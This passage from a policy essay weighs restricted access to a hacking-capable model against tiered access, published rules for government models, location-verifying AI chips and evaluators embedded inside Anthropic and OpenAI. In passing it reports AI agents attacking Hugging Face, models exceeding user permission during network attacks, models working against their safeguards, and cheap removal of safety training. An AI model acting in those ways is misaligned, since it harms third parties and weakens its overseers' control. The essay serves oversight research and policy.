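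But some officials outside the United States praised Anthropic for limiting access, including Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Canada's AI minister. Their praise is compatible with the banks' complaint, since a regulator can want to keep a dangerous model from the public and still want the banks it supervises to be able to test their defences with it.

Anthropic partly answered the complaint on June 2 by extending the programme to more than 15 countries. Ten days later, the US government's order shut out every foreign user. Even a European bank on the approved list can now reasonably worry about relying on an American model. Mistral's decision is only one example, but it shows how restricting a capability can encourage its spread. Each new developer also adds a model whose safeguards and customers Anthropic doesn't control.

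Individuals and small security teams have a similar complaint. Brett Goldstein argued in The New York Times that Mythos put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's October tiers help those who can pass the checks, while criminals can look for a stolen account or wait for an unrestricted model.

#### Researchers who can't repeat the tests

Outsiders without access to a model cannot repeat its developer's tests. The developer could exaggerate the model's abilities to impress customers or understate its faults to avoid regulation, and outsiders might not be able to tell from the published scores. When Anthropic released its first Mythos results, an independent security researcher objected that no outsider could verify the numbers. The UK AI Security Institute later tested the models, but a government tester has its own priorities, and the institute's US counterpart has stopped publishing.

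Restricting access doesn't have to exclude researchers. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose requiring access for auditors and for red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer could admit a few dozen university researchers, log their work and let them publish results without dangerous details. The main risk is favouritism. If the developer chooses the researchers and can remove them at will, critics may be refused access or may soften their criticism to keep it.

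#### Faults that only ordinary use reveals

A small group of users will also miss some faults. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one in 100,000 conversations. A public service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 examples daily. A restricted channel with 20,000 conversations a day would produce one every five days, and probably none if its users were all security engineers.

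Anthropic's pairing of models is a good reply to this objection. Fable has the same weights as the matching version of Mythos, so the public can expose faults in Fable that Mythos shares. A developer that restricts the whole model loses this help. The public can't expose faults that appear only in restricted tasks, such as a tendency to exceed the user's permission while attacking a network, so the approved users need to do more testing to find those.

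### How long a restriction can last

Even a perfectly enforced restriction works only until other developers catch up. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 in the first half of 2026, it estimated that the model's general performance was three to six months behind that of the leading frontier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Frontier companies also have newer models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer.

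If open models lag by three to six months, one as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, would arrive between early July and early October. But overall performance is a poor guide to hacking ability. Opus 4.8 comes close to Mythos in most ways but is far behind at writing exploits, the ability that matters most here, and the same could be true of an open model.

Safeguards offer little protection once an open model has the ability. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama model with under $200 of computing.

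A delay of several months can still help defenders who have the staff to use it, though many companies will need longer to replace weak cryptography. The restriction should therefore be matched to a specific defensive task and reviewed when an open model reaches the same ability. After that, keeping the hosted model from honest defenders achieves little, because attackers can use the open one.

Some governments might instead try to stop the release of open models at the frontier. In 2024 a US government agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risk. The evidence on hacking is stronger now, but an American restriction would bind American developers, while many of the best open models are Chinese. Open models also let people work privately, adapt AI to neglected languages and avoid depending on a handful of companies. A ban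 would make these things harder even if other countries joined it.

### Keeping restriction but adding oversight

Four proposals try to keep dangerous capabilities out of most hands without leaving the remaining users and developers unchecked.

| Proposal | Main costs | Who has to agree | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers of access by capability | A public body to classify models; slower or narrower access | Legislatures, and eventually other countries | Open models from countries that don't take part |
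| Published rules for government models | Little money, but less secrecy and freedom to change course | The developer and the government customer, or a legislature | Breaches that nobody detects |
| Hardware that controls where models run | New chips and years of security research | Chip makers, data centre owners and eventually several states | Harmful use on an approved chip |
| Assessors inside developers | Salaries, staff time and some risk to trade secrets | The developer; a legislature, to make access permanent | What customers do with the model |

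#### Tiers of access

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use a learning model, even anonymously, and download its weights. Researchers and businesses would get more capable models, with identity checks and record-keeping that increase with capability. Frontier models would go only to vetted organisations, and their weights would not be available for public download.

A model would get a tier from 1 to 3 for each of four things: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest result decides:

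T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}

A model with modest capabilities that controls a power grid would belong in tier 3 because of D alone. This prevents a developer from getting a dangerous model into a lower tier by stating a harmless-sounding purpose.

Under the same rule, the public would apparently lose access to Fable, because its capability would put it in tier 3 and good safeguards could not lower its tier. But another part of Toh and Jain's framework allows broader access as a model's demonstrated safety improves. A regulator would have to decide which idea takes priority.

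Autonomy causes a similar problem. A system at level 3 on Toh and Jain's scale from 0 to 4 works for extended periods with authority to act outside the conversation, which pushes it towards the top tier. Many programming agents now fit that description. Applied strictly, the scheme would require companies to get approval for fairly ordinary office software.

Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes or an international standards body to set the tiers, because developers would otherwise be rating their own models. Setting tiers would be a much larger job than testing. The UK institute, whose budget is about $80 million a year, doesn't license users or decide who may buy a model. An agency that did both would need more staff, an appeals process and protection from political pressure. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some weights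 would still leak.

#### Published rules for government models

Governments and developers could publish the rules that a government's models must follow. Davidson and his co-authors want such rules to forbid help with a coup. Such a ban is compatible with "any lawful use", because a coup is unlawful. It fits less well with the Pentagon's draft request for "minimal refusal rates", since a model trained to refuse almost nothing might also help with an unlawful order.

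Publishing the rule would let outsiders compare it with the public version of the model and argue about gaps before an emergency. It could also show an enemy what a military model won't do. That risk seems small for basic limits, because the law of war is already public, and operational instructions could remain secret.

Patell and Guest explain why a promise may not be enough. A public promise is a way of "tying hands", since breaking it damages a government's reputation. But that damage may look trivial if powerful AI offers a large enough advantage. A new president may also have different aims from the one who made the promise. Their argument concerns promises to foreign rivals, whom American voters may not care about protecting. Voters would probably care more about a broken promise not to spy on them, if they found out about it.

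An independent tester could check the government's version of a model against the published rules. On a classified network, the tester would need a security clearance, and permission to report a failure to someone outside the agency. The developer and the Pentagon could put this arrangement in a contract, or Congress could require it.

#### Hardware that controls where a model runs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to prove its identity. The second processor could also stop the chip from running if the owner broke a rule.

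The chip could exchange signals with a trusted landmark to check its location. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometres away. This could show, for example, that a chip sold to a data centre in Norway hadn't been moved to Russia, though it would not reveal the chip's exact location.

The developer could also encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips and only with its safeguards switched on. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one state could then give another permanent, private use of a model without letting it copy the weights or remove the safeguards. That would address Europe's fear of losing access. But if the developer couldn't revoke access, it also couldn't cut off a user who found a way to misuse the model. The two sides would have to choose between guaranteed access and the ability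 to revoke it, or agree on who may revoke it.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to have weaker security. The hardware's casing would have to resist attacks by states with time and money. Military equipment is harder still, because a force could swap the approved chip in a drone for another during a war. Hardware that proves which model and safeguards are running doesn't prove what the answers are used for. An approved chip could still run an unlawful surveillance project if the safeguards failed to detect it.

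Chip makers, their customers and governments would all have to accept the extra cost and the risk that a fault shuts down useful machines. States would also have to agree on who can change the rules, which is the hardest political question. The design is flexible enough to give that power to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, so it doesn't settle the question.

### Assessors inside the companies

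Developers can host outside assessors without new chips or treaties, and companies have already started to do so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside banks.

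Testing a model just before release can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The problem arose well before the final version that outside testers normally see, so neither testing that version nor restricting customers would have prevented it.

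#### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some details would help attackers or competitors, but METR can examine those details and publish its conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

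On November 5, METR published its first findings under close access, from the study that estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

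Earlier in the year, four developers had given METR access to internal models and private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. The difference is probably largely because that report covered the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside companies, while the speed of a company's research is much closer to a trade secret.

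METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. It reviewed a private version of the company's August risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders would have had little basis for that challenge without inside access.

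Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts no payment for these assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free use of their models. The November disagreement is some evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic, but it doesn't answer the point about authority, because METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act, whereas the law gives a bank supervisor powers that the bank can't cancel.

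#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) examines their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail on two of the assessors.

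| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
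| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

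Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can't publish it, but can disclose that OpenAI declined and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but also makes it harder for an employee to expose a problem that left no record.

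NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports another obstacle. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them without having been approved by the company in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other staff.

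Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read internal messages would miss much of what happens at work. Still, Apollo and METR will see training data and records that outsiders almost never get.

#### Paying for it and making it last

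Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Apollo's six people for four months amount to two person-years, so the pilot costs about $800,000 if a person-year costs $400,000, including overheads. At the same rate, twenty permanent assessors at each of six developers would cost about $48 million a year. Finding 120 qualified people without close ties to those companies would be harder, and the companies' engineers would have to spend time answering their questions.

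Assessors who take no money from developers need donors or public funding. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a common fund, would spread the cost without letting any company choose which assessors are paid. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also stressed the need for expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports. A second team could then check the first team's results, which matters when the public can't see the evidence.

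Developers can start and end these arrangements on their own. To make the access permanent, a legislature would have to require it, protect employees who speak to assessors, and appoint someone other than the developer to settle disputes over redactions. It would also have to extend the requirement to government customers. An assessor inside Anthropic can study how the company trains Claude Gov but can't see what the Pentagon asks the model to do. To see that, assessors with security clearances would also have to work inside the Pentagon and report to someone the Pentagon can't dismiss.
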